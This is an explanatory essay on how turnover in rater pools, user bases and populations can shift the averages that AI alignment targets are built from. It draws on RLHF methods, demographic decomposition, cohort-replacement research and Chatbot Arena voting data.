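# Whether population turnover counts as genuine value change for AI alignment targets

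## How an average can change when nobody changes their mind

An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or principles that developers train an AI system to act on. Developers get part of it by asking a group of people to judge what a good answer looks like, then training the system on those judgments. The average opinion in such a group can change through conversion or turnover. Conversion is a change in the values of people who remain in the group. Turnover is a change in who belongs to it, through birth, death, migration, joining, leaving or recruitment. If the newcomers think differently from the people they replace, turnover moves the average even when nobody changes their mind.

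Social scientists have for decades distinguished changes in people's opinions from changes in who makes up the population. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, pointed out that most talk about public opinion assumes it moves because opinions change, and overlooks the possibility that it moves "because publics change". It is easy to overlook the same possibility with AI systems, since the people whose judgments shape them also come and go.

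### From people's judgments to a target

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay it out in three steps. Developers first tune a language model (a program that has learnt to write by predicting text) on good example answers. They then show people two or more of its answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A person who does this is a rater. From the raters' choices the developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

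$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In the last step, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Liu and colleagues stress that raters' feedback is noisy and varies from person to person, but the standard version gives each answer a single score rather than one per rater. If 46% of raters choose A over B, A scores slightly lower than B, but if 58% choose A, it scores higher. The mix of raters therefore directly affects what the system learns.

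Developers collect human comparisons of model answers repeatedly, mostly for reasons unrelated to tracking public opinion. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, because models differ in how they write. A new model therefore needs new comparisons. In the typical contract Lambert describes, a vendor delivers them in weekly batches over about six weeks. Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. Each round of data reflects the opinions of whoever is rating at the time.

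Raters are only one source of the target. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, human feedback on ordinary chats made up the vast majority of alignment training for the company's Claude 4 models, while later training adds documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants the model to have. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company revises it as it learns about users' preferences and hears from the public. Developers also use AI systems in place of human raters, in proportions that Lambert says are unknown for the latest models. Human preferences are still used, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists them among the training data, as does a July 2026 summary of training content from Google (2026). Turnover can thus reach a system through the votes in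 a dataset or through a document that the developer revises after hearing from a public with new people in it.

### The people who answer and the people they stand for

A dataset's rater pool is the set of raters whose judgments it contains. The reference population is the people whose values developers want the target to represent, whether or not they supplied any data. The two groups are rarely the same. Lambert notes that professional workforces now generate the datasets for the most popular language models, and hardly anyone thinks those models should serve the values of professional raters in particular.

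OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how wide the gap can be between the people a company consults and the people it serves, even when it sets out to consult the public. OpenAI wants its systems to reflect the values of "all the people we serve", but it consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of a set of prompts on which people might reasonably differ, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the pool was small relative to the world's population, that requiring participants to read English skewed the selection, and that the method does not yet capture how principles shift over time.

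Suppose the company recruited a thousand new people two years later and got a different average. It might have drawn a different sample from the same public, the public's membership might have changed, or people might have changed their minds. We couldn't tell which from the new average alone.

### A worked example

A hypothetical population of 1,000 people disagrees about some practice. Its older and younger groups are defined by year of birth, so nobody moves between them as time passes. At first, the older group has 600 people, 30% of whom support the practice, and the younger group has 400, 70% of whom support it. That makes 180 older supporters and 280 younger ones, or 460 in all, so average support is 46%.

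Some years later, 300 members of the older group have died and 300 people have joined the younger group, so the population is now 30% old and 70% young. Assume that nobody has changed their mind, and that the people who died and the newcomers were typical of their groups. The population has lost 90 supporters and gained 210. Average support is now 58%, so the minority view has become the majority view.

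If some people also change their minds, support might rise from 30% to 40% among the old and from 70% to 75% among the young. With the new population shares, the average would then be 64.5%, 18.5 points above where it began.

How much of the 18.5 points is due to turnover? Demographers have a standard way of answering this, which Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between two populations. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, restate it, and it works equally well for one population at two dates. Write s for a group's share of the population and v for support within the group, with 1 and 2 for the earlier and later date. Then the change in the average is

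$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{v_{k1}+v_{k2}}{2}\,(s_{k2}-s_{k1})}_{\text{turnover}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{s_{k1}+s_{k2}}{2}\,(v_{k2}-v_{k1})}_{\text{conversion}}$$

where the sum runs over the groups k. The turnover part multiplies each group's change in share by its average support over the two dates. The conversion part multiplies each group's change in support by its average share. For the example:

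- Turnover: the old lose 30 points of share at an average support of 35%, which takes away 10.5 points. The young gain 30 points of share at an average support of 72.5%, which adds 21.75. The net effect is 11.25 points.
- Conversion: support among the old rises by 10 points at an average share of 45%, which adds 4.5 points. Support among the young rises by 5 points at an average share of 55%, which adds 2.75. The total is 7.25 points.

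So turnover accounts for about three fifths of the 18.5-point rise. That share depends on averaging the weights, which is a convention. With other weightings, turnover contributes 12 points and conversion 6.5 if all the turnover comes first, or 10.5 and 8 if all the conversion does. A three-part version assigns 12 points to turnover, 8 to conversion and minus 1.5 to the interaction between them.

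With only two groups, the turnover part is the shift in shares times the gap in support between the groups: 0.30 × 37.5 = 11.25. If old and young agreed, the gap would be zero, and no number of deaths and arrivals would change the average. Turnover matters on questions where the people leaving and the people arriving disagree, which will often be the contested ones.

The replacement of older generations by younger ones and change within generations can also offset each other, so the average can stay steady while both are happening. Between 1973 and 1991, the share of American adults who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose by only 3.5 points. In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) used regression to estimate that generational replacement raised the share by 4.8 points, while change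 within generations lowered it by 4.6. These are fitted figures, so they need not add up to the observed rise.

The formula counts any change within a group as conversion, which is right in the example only because the people who leave or join each group are assumed to be typical of it. In a real generation, immigrants arrive and death rates differ by social class, so some of what looks like conversion is turnover within the generation. Kranjac and Wagmiller add that the effects of growing older get mixed into both the conversion and turnover parts.

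Oaxaca and Sierminska observe that the arithmetic requires only each group's share and rate, not records on individuals. A developer that recorded a few facts about its raters could run it on its own data. Outsiders mostly lack the data to do this. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

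### Three things a shifted average can mean

If a developer has only the average from its rater pool, at least three different histories could explain exactly the earlier rise from 46% to 58%. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the old first and the young second.

| What happened | Shares in the population | Shares in the rater pool | Support in each group | Average in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
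| Starting point | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 | 46% |
| A different sample of the same population | 60 / 40 | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 | 58% |
| A population with different members | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 | 30 / 70 | 58% |
| The same people with different values | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 42 / 82 | 58% |

Sometimes the average changes only because the sample does, as when the vendor recruits more young raters while the reference population stays the same. The developer can correct this measurement error by weighting the raters to match the population's true shares of 60% and 40%, which returns the average to 46%. This works at least when the developer knows the true shares and which traits of the raters matter.

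When the population itself has new members, the same reweighting would be a mistake, or at least a judgment call. The 58% accurately describes the current members, and weighting back to 60 and 40 would give the opinion of a population that no longer exists. Yet nobody has changed their mind, so it is unclear whether to say that the population has changed its values or that a different population has replaced it.

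An average can change because the same people come to hold different values. To establish that, a researcher has to follow individuals, and even then a changed answer may not be a changed value. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session repeated the same six cases, and 404 people completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Turnover cannot explain these changes, because each person's answers are compared only with their own other answers. But Keswani and colleagues do not attribute all of the changes to moral change. Some participants may have thought the matter through, while others may have been tired or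 paying less attention, and the choices alone do not show which. People's standards can also shift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that the same voters on a public comparison site grew harsher toward AI models that had not changed. These voters may only have come to expect more of what they already wanted.

Keswani and colleagues go on to ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier moral preference, the later one or neither when the person's preferences change. A person who remembers holding the first view can say whether the second is an improvement. When the change comes from turnover, nobody has held both views and can compare them. In the example, none of the 300 people who died or the 300 who joined ever switched from the minority view to the majority one.

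A developer who sees the figure rise from 46% to 58% therefore has to decide first which population the target refers to. It could be the raters, the users, the citizens of a country, everyone now alive, or a group that also includes the dead or the unborn. If that population has actually gained and lost members, the developer must then decide whether the turnover is a genuine change in the population's values or only a change in whose values are averaged, and, if it is genuine, whether the AI should follow it.

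## How much of society's value change comes from generational replacement

Cohort replacement is the process by which younger cohorts, or groups of people born in the same period, take the place of older ones as these die. Social scientists have argued for decades about how much of the change in public values it explains. Adults seem to make few lasting changes of mind on most questions, so replacement looks like the natural explanation when opinion drifts. But American opinion on same-sex marriage moved unusually fast, and most of that shift came from people changing their minds.

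### Inglehart's prediction

The best-known theory of value change through replacement comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Inglehart, in *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, suggested in 1971 that new conditions of upbringing were altering the basic priorities of whole generations in rich countries. Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, builds the theory on two hypotheses:

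- **The scarcity hypothesis.** People put the highest value on their most pressing needs. When survival is uncertain they care most about economic and physical security, which Inglehart calls materialist priorities. When they can take survival for granted they give more weight to free speech, self-expression and having a say, which Inglehart calls post-materialist.
- **The socialisation hypothesis.** People don't adjust their priorities as soon as conditions change. Their basic values largely reflect the conditions of their childhood and youth, and change little after that.

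Together these imply a long delay. When a poor country becomes secure, adults who grew up in hardship keep their old priorities. The first people raised in security reach adulthood fifteen or twenty years later, and the country's average priorities then shift as they and later generations replace older ones. Priorities depend on how secure people feel, so the welfare state matters as well as income. A lasting economic decline should reverse the process by producing more materialist generations.

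In 1970, interviewers in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands asked people to pick their country's two most important goals from a list of four. People who chose maintaining order and fighting rising prices counted as materialists, those who chose free speech and giving people more say counted as post-materialists, and those who chose one of each counted as mixed. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older, but post-materialists were slightly ahead among those aged 18 to 25.

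One survey can't show that replacement will change anything, however, because people may become more materialist as they age. In that case the young of 1970 would end up like the old of 1970, new young people would replace them, and the average would stay the same. Inglehart therefore followed the cohorts through surveys up to 2006. Recessions and inflation temporarily made every cohort more materialist, but the cohorts recovered, and most ended slightly more post-materialist than they began. Over the same period, the population went from four materialists for every post-materialist to slightly more post-materialists than materialists. According to *Value Change over a Third of a Century* (2015), the political scientist Gabriel Almond had already called Inglehart's work one of the few successful predictions in the discipline.

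By 2006 the shift toward post-materialism was slowing. The two youngest cohorts were no more post-materialist than the two before them, which Inglehart attributed to stagnant real incomes, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. The gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts had shrunk to less than half its 1970 size. Inglehart expected the shift to end once the last pre-war cohorts had died, unless life became more secure again.

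### Why nobody can fully separate ageing from the times

A person's answer may depend on how old they are (an age effect), on what is happening when the interviewer calls (a period effect) and on when they were born (a cohort effect). Suppose support for something changes by *a* points with each year of age, *p* points with each calendar year and *c* points with each later year of birth:

$$\text{support} = \text{constant} + a\cdot\text{age} + p\cdot\text{year} + c\cdot\text{birth year}$$

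Age equals survey year minus birth year, so we can add any number to the effects of age (*a*) and birth year (*c*) and subtract it from the effect of survey year (*p*) without changing the predictions. More data of the same kind won't separate the three effects. Researchers have to bring in an outside assumption, such as that ageing has no effect on views about the topic.

If a cohort's average values stay level over the years, its members may have been unaffected by age or events. But ageing may instead have made them more materialist about as fast as growing prosperity made them less so. This possibility weakens Inglehart's case against ageing as the explanation for value differences between age groups. W. Phillips Shively raised the objection in a 1991 review, arguing that Inglehart had not definitively ruled out ageing.

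Turnover can still be separated from conversion, because the split requires only sums that can be estimated from the data. Following one cohort over time gives the ageing and period effects combined (*a* + *p*), and comparing neighbouring cohorts on the same date gives the cohort effect minus the ageing effect (*c* − *a*). But the split is hard to interpret. Between 1973 and 1991, by Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimate, replacement raised American acceptance of same-sex relations while change within cohorts lowered it by almost as much. Ageing alone would produce that pattern if people grew less accepting as they got older and young people kept starting out more accepting. A real difference between generations would also produce it if the period made everyone less tolerant. In the first case replacement only keeps average acceptance level, while in the second it is moving society towards greater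 acceptance, which will become visible once the hostile period ends.

### Western Europe with and without replacement

Paul Abramson and Inglehart devised a way to measure how much replacement contributes to value change. Their score is the percentage of post-materialists minus the percentage of materialists. They imagined a population in which the cohorts of 1970 never die and nobody new reaches adulthood. Each cohort keeps its 1970 share of the population, but its score changes as it did in the real surveys. Any rise in the imaginary population's score must come from people changing their values (conversion), and replacement accounts for the rest of the real rise.

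The results for 1970 to 1984 strongly support replacement as the source of the change. Tormos (2012) repeated the calculation in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning* and found that the actual score rose by about 0.63 points a year, while the score calculated without replacement had no trend. Abramson and Inglehart (1992) extended the work to 1990 and added Denmark and Ireland in *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies*. Replacement was the major force behind the shift in France, Italy and Ireland, and contributed to it in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. Values in Belgium hardly changed, and might have become more materialist without replacement.

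Abramson and Inglehart also reported that one of their earlier projections had been too low. All six cohorts they could follow between 1985 and 1990 had moved towards post-materialism. They explained that they could forecast deaths and arrivals, but not events that would affect everybody.

Tormos extended the series to 1999 and argued that 1970 to 1984 had been an unusual period, in which economic trouble held every cohort back. Over the longer period, a trend line fitted to the real population rises by 26.8 points and one fitted to the imaginary population rises by 16.9, so conversion accounts for 63% of the rise. Tormos also gives three versions that drop the oldest cohorts once they become a small part of the sample, with shares of up to 76%. Dropping them is reasonable because few members remain to interview, and the survivors tend to be better off and more post-materialist than those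 who died. But it also removes the most materialist people from a population that is supposed to have no turnover. Some turnover then gets counted as conversion, so 63% is the cleaner figure.

Even that figure depends heavily on fitting a line. The actual score rose by only about 15 points, from −27.6 in 1970 to −12.3 in 1999. Applying the 1970 shares to the cohort scores that Tormos lists for 1999 gives the imaginary population a score of about −24. By this method, conversion accounts for roughly 4 of the 15 points, though the scores for the oldest cohorts rest on very few people. The two methods disagree because the cohorts moved strongly towards post-materialism during the 1980s and then partly moved back. Tormos is right that adults of all ages shifted together for years at a time, but Inglehart seems right that much of that shift didn't last.

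These also may not have been changes in values. One of the four goals on the list is fighting rising prices, and people choose it more often when prices are rising. Abramson and Inglehart found that the correlation between inflation and materialism ranged from 0.33 in Belgium to 0.87 in the Netherlands. Tormos accepts that the index has conceptual flaws and cites critics who deny that it measures a fundamental value.

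### Do adults change their minds for good?

The European surveys interviewed different people each time, so they show how a cohort's average moved but not whether any individual changed. For that, researchers need a panel, in which they interview the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used panels to compare two views of adult attitudes. According to the settled dispositions model, adults mostly keep the attitudes they formed when young, and their later deviations are temporary. According to the active updating model, adults make lasting changes in response to new experience. If *y* is person *i*'s answer at interview *t* and *v* is whatever affects them at that moment, the two models are

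$$\text{settled dispositions: } y_{it} = U_i + v_{it} \qquad\qquad \text{active updating: } y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

In the first model, each answer is the person's fixed tendency *U* plus a temporary influence. In the second, each answer starts from the previous one, so an influence carries over to later answers.

Two interviews can't tell these apart. Someone who answers "no" and then "yes" may have changed their mind or may just be wavering. A third interview helps. If the person has updated, "yes" is the new starting point and the first answer gives no further help in predicting the third. If the person has a settled disposition, the two earlier answers are equally good clues to it, and the third is as likely to be "no" as "yes". Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight the second answer deserves:

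$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\varphi\, y_{i2} + (1-\varphi)\, y_{i1}]$$

A φ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers predict the third equally well, as expected if people's dispositions are settled. A φ near 1 suggests active updating. The other number, β, measures how predictable people's answers are.

They applied this to 183 items on attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In its panels from 2006 to 2014, each person gave three interviews over about four years. For 75 items, about 40%, they found no sign of active updating. Most estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

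One item asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them were wavering, about half, or 129, would be expected to repeat the new answer at the third, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That estimate is a little low, because people who really changed shouldn't be counted among those expected to split evenly. Correcting for this gives about 37 people, or 1.6%, which is still few. This item had a higher φ than three quarters of the others.

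On some items, including general political views and whether people can be trusted, adults showed evidence of updating only up to age 30. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest φ, but probably because the president changed between interviews and people were rating a different person.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) returned to the same items with a method that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the last one. They analysed each panel separately, giving 536 item-panel combinations. The settled dispositions model did better in 71% of them and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three items favoured active updating in every panel, and they concern habits or possessions rather than opinions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going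 to a bar.

### Few converts can still move an average

Given these results, a reasonable first guess is that an individual adult's dispositions are settled. But the results don't show how much of a change in the population's average comes from generational replacement.

An attitude that looks settled within a four-year panel may still change over twenty years, or after a dramatic event. Measurement error also makes lasting change harder to see, because an answer to a misunderstood question looks the same as one given in a passing mood. Neither method estimates how many people change. Vaisey and Kiley's method favours active updating whenever there is meaningful evidence that anyone has changed for good, so the 16% is a share of item-panels and doesn't measure the share of people who changed.

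Kiley and Vaisey's method can also miss change that everybody shares. If everybody moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ doesn't reflect it, even though people changing their minds in this way would move the society's average. The later paper partly addresses this problem. A model with no lasting individual change and no movement in the average fitted 83% of the item-panels acceptably, so on most topics there was little shift to miss.

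Replacement is also slow. Over the 45 years to 2018, change within cohorts raised American acceptance of same-sex relations by an average of about 1.2 points every two years, and replacement raised it by about 0.8. If one or two adults in a hundred make a lasting change every two years, they can shift average opinion faster than replacement does, provided nearly all of them move in the same direction. If their changes cancel out, replacement will determine where the average goes.

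Kiley and Vaisey compared American attitudes toward gay marriage and legal marijuana, both of which gained considerable support. They found strong signs that people had updated their views on marriage but only weak signs of this on marijuana, and concluded that generational replacement had driven the recent change on marijuana. A developer who discounted turnover would therefore follow most of the trend on marriage but little of the trend on marijuana.

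### Same-sex marriage

Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that the share of Americans who thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. Generational replacement alone could hardly have caused this rise. Even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult had supported it, nearly half the adult population would have had to turn over in 28 years.

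In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, Baunach (2011) attributed about two thirds of the change in attitudes to people changing their minds and one third to cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey's panel data are consistent with this, within their limits. All six of their items on gay rights showed active updating, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing position.

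Kranjac and Wagmiller cover a longer period, but they measure whether people think sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all", which is different from supporting same-sex marriage. Acceptance rose by 47 points between 1973 and 2018. They attribute 58% of the rise to change within cohorts and 37% to replacement. The shares don't add up to 100% because they are fitted estimates. The table divides their figures into periods and adds the rate per decade.

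| Period | Total rise (points) | Change within cohorts | Replacement | Within cohorts, per decade | Replacement, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 2.7 |
| 1991–2002 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| 2002–2018 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 5.1 |

Generational replacement raised the average slowly throughout, while conversion (people changing their minds) lowered it at first, then began raising it and became much faster. Replacement's share of the rise therefore depends on the dates chosen. It was more than 100% in the first period, when conversion was offsetting part of its effect, and about 31% in the last. Even at its fastest, replacement moved the average by about half a point a year, so a developer who collected new judgments from the American public every year would struggle to notice its effect from one round to the next.

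The percentages also depend on choices in the analysis. When Kranjac and Wagmiller kept all four of the survey's answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", the split for the whole period narrowed to 52% and 45%. When they controlled for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the replacement effect fell by 46%, while the effect within cohorts hardly changed. So a good part of the replacement effect seems to have come from differences in these characteristics between newer and older cohorts, rather than from when people were born.

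Support for same-sex marriage has since slipped. In 2026, 65% of American adults told Gallup that it should be legal, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023 (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026). The poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of four points, according to The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*. If the earlier polls were similar, a six-point drop is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. But the share who find gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell, from 71% in 2022 to 62%, which makes a real decline more likely.

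Cohort replacement is a poor explanation for the fall in Americans' support for same-sex marriage. Younger Americans have consistently been more supportive than older ones, and Gallup argued in 2024 that support should start growing again in the coming decades if they and later generations remain so. Some adults have therefore probably turned against same-sex marriage. Most of the fall is among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2021 and 2022, the highest Gallup has recorded for them, to 37% in 2026. Part of that drop may reflect turnover in who identifies as Republican. If supporters of same-sex marriage stopped calling themselves Republicans, the party's figure would fall without anybody changing their mind about marriage, but the national figure would not fall.

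### Sensitive topics in eight countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. The World Values Survey, which has put the same questions to people in many countries since 1981, allows a wider comparison. Researchers took 56 of its questions in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States, and fitted two models to each question in each country. The first predicts a person's answer only from their birth cohort. The second also lets each cohort's average move in a straight line over time. They then divided the share of variance that the first model explains by the share that the second explains:

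$$\tau = \frac{R^2_{\text{cohort only}}}{R^2_{\text{cohort and year}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that allowing for change within cohorts barely improves the prediction. The researchers measured how sensitive each topic was by asking 802 people across the eight countries how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss. Opinion on sensitive topics had not changed more than on others overall, but these topics tended to have higher ratios. Where opinion on abortion, euthanasia or divorce had changed a lot, differences between cohorts explained most of the variation. Change within cohorts mattered more for confidence in institutions and for views on raising children. The researchers suggest that people may hold sensitive beliefs more deeply, or discuss them so little that they seldom hear a reason to reconsider.

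The ratio can be much higher than replacement's share of the change, so a ratio of 0.89 doesn't mean that replacement produced 89% of it. Suppose adults are spread evenly from age 18 to 78, surveys are spread evenly over 40 years, and support rises by the same amount from one birth year to the next as it does within each cohort from one calendar year to the next. Replacement and conversion then each contribute exactly half of the trend, yet the ratio is 0.89. If cohorts don't differ and the entire trend is conversion, the ratio is still 0.31.

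Gaps between generations can explain much of the variance in values even when they add only moderately to the trend, for two reasons. First, variance measures differences between people, and any one survey includes people born up to 60 years apart. Second, the latest-born cohorts appear only in the later surveys, so birth year partly stands in for the survey date.

This resolves an apparent conflict over gay rights. In the World Values Survey, the American ratio for whether homosexuality is justifiable is about 0.67. Under the simplified assumptions above, that corresponds to conversion producing about three quarters of the trend, roughly as the American decompositions would suggest, even though a ratio that high seems to favor replacement. The finding on sensitive topics needs the same care. Generations may disagree more about abortion and euthanasia than about whether children should learn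 imagination, which would raise the ratio for the sensitive topics whether or not replacement was the main cause of change.

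## Who joins and leaves the users and raters of AI systems

An electorate changes slowly because people belong to it for most of their lives. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, newcomers would replace about one in sixty of them each year. The users and raters of an AI system can join and leave within weeks, so turnover can change their average opinion much faster than generational replacement changes a country's.

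### The changing users of ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) follows the use of OpenAI's assistant from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The early users appear to have been mostly men, since roughly 80% of weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Among users whose names could be classified as typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

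On a question where male and female users differ by 10 points, a 15-point shift in their shares moves the average by 1.5 points. The shares among ChatGPT's users shifted that much in 18 months, which would move the average by one point a year. By comparison, generational replacement never raised American acceptance of same-sex relations by much more than half a point a year.

Much of the turnover comes from people joining. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1 billion people in August 2026. If the two figures count users in the same way, at least 30% of the 2026 users were not among the 2025 users. An electorate in which one in sixty voters is new each year would take 18 years to change that much.

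New users can also push the average age in the opposite direction from generational replacement. Gizmodo reported that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the 2025 study, which excluded anyone under 18. In the year to August 2026, the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country, and by more than 10 points in France and Czechia. Aging alone could hardly explain a 10-point rise, since people who had just turned 35 would have to send a tenth of all messages. On questions where older people are more conservative, the average user could become more conservative while the country becomes more liberal.

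The mix of countries is changing too. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. These trends can offset each other. An OpenAI report on India found that users there are noticeably younger than the global average and that men still outnumber women, so growth in India makes the worldwide user base younger and more male.

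Several of these figures count messages, which gives heavy users more weight. The over-35s' share can rise because more of them join or because existing users in that age group write more. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start. What people use the assistant for also changes. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. More than two thirds of the growth in such messages took place within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, so newcomers with different habits were not the main cause. This is a change in behaviour and not necessarily in values, but it shows that fast turnover need not be the main reason a user base changes.

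Much of the preference data comes from hired raters rather than users. Developers publish little about how long these raters stay, but the pools can be very small. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI used about 40 mostly English-speaking raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If 40 raters judge equal numbers of answers, replacing one with someone who holds the opposite view on a question moves the average by 2.5 percentage points. The typical data contract that Lambert describes lasts about six weeks, so a developer could have an entirely new pool for the next contract.

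Once a developer has collected a dataset, it stays the same even if its raters or the system's users change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) criticises training one reward model on a limited pool at one point in time and then using it to serve billions of people whose needs keep changing. Turnover therefore changes the alignment target only when developers collect new data. Until then, it widens the gap between the people who supplied the data and the people using the system.

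### Harsher voters on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing AI models, makes it roughly possible to follow individual raters and so to tell turnover from raters changing their minds. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

Chen and colleagues studied votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. Voters turned over very quickly, and only 6% of voter identifiers appeared over a span of a month or more. Those identifiers accounted for 29% of the votes.

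The analysis gives each pair its own baseline and estimates how the chance of a "both are bad" vote changes from month to month:

$$P(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \cdot \text{months since May 2023}$$

Because the models are fixed, β should reflect changes in the voters, their prompts or the site. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, a fast rise given that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes on average. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to be the reason, since controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty lowered the estimate only to 1.63, and it was still 1.30 for easy English prompts. Changes to the site's design or to how companies ran the models didn't account for the rise either.

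Earlier research on product reviews attributed falling ratings to turnover, because early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do. On Chatbot Arena, though, the same voters became harsher over time. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When Chen and colleagues compared the same voter on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though from far fewer votes. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

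We can't label the 1.90 conversion and the 1.25 turnover and work out each one's share of the rise, because they add up to 3.15, far more than the 1.71 they would have to explain. The same problem arises with age, period and cohort, since a voter's time on the site equals the date of the vote minus the date of arrival. Following one voter over time gives the effect of time on the site plus the effect of the period, and comparing first votes gives the effect of arrival date plus the effect of the period, so adding the two slopes counts the period effect twice.

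If better AI raised everyone's standards by 1.5 points a month, including those of people who had never visited the site, both slopes would be 1.5. Turnover would contribute nothing, because newcomers would be exactly as harsh as the voters they joined. Turnover raises the average only if the people arriving are harsher than the people leaving. The Arena data contain little evidence of this. Within the same month, votes cast after ten or more earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from less experienced voters. So newcomers were, if anything, milder than the regulars, and since most of those who left were also inexperienced, the net effect of turnover was probably small.

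The site identifies voters by network address, so it can't reliably tell returning voters from newcomers. People who share an office or university network may count as one voter, so turnover among them can look like one person changing. Someone who votes from a new address counts as a newcomer, so some "first votes" come from people who have voted before, and turnover looks faster than it is. Besides having seen better AI, later arrivals may also be different kinds of people from earlier ones.

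The voters' standard for an acceptable answer changed, but as far as the data show, which answer they preferred did not. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. A stricter standard that lowers both answers' scores equally does not change the gap between them, and the standard RLHF formula uses only that gap. A reward model trained on which answer won would therefore have learnt much the same thing throughout 2024, while one trained on whether answers were acceptable would have learnt a different standard each month.

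Voters' values may have changed even though the rankings stayed steady, because the stronger model's share is pooled over many pairs and opposite changes could cancel out. The published log contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can use it to check whether voters changed their views on, say, how a model should discuss abortion. Nor can anyone use it to tell whether voters raised their standards or read more closely. The models improved at an almost constant rate over those months, so anything else that grew steadily then could equally have made voters harsher.

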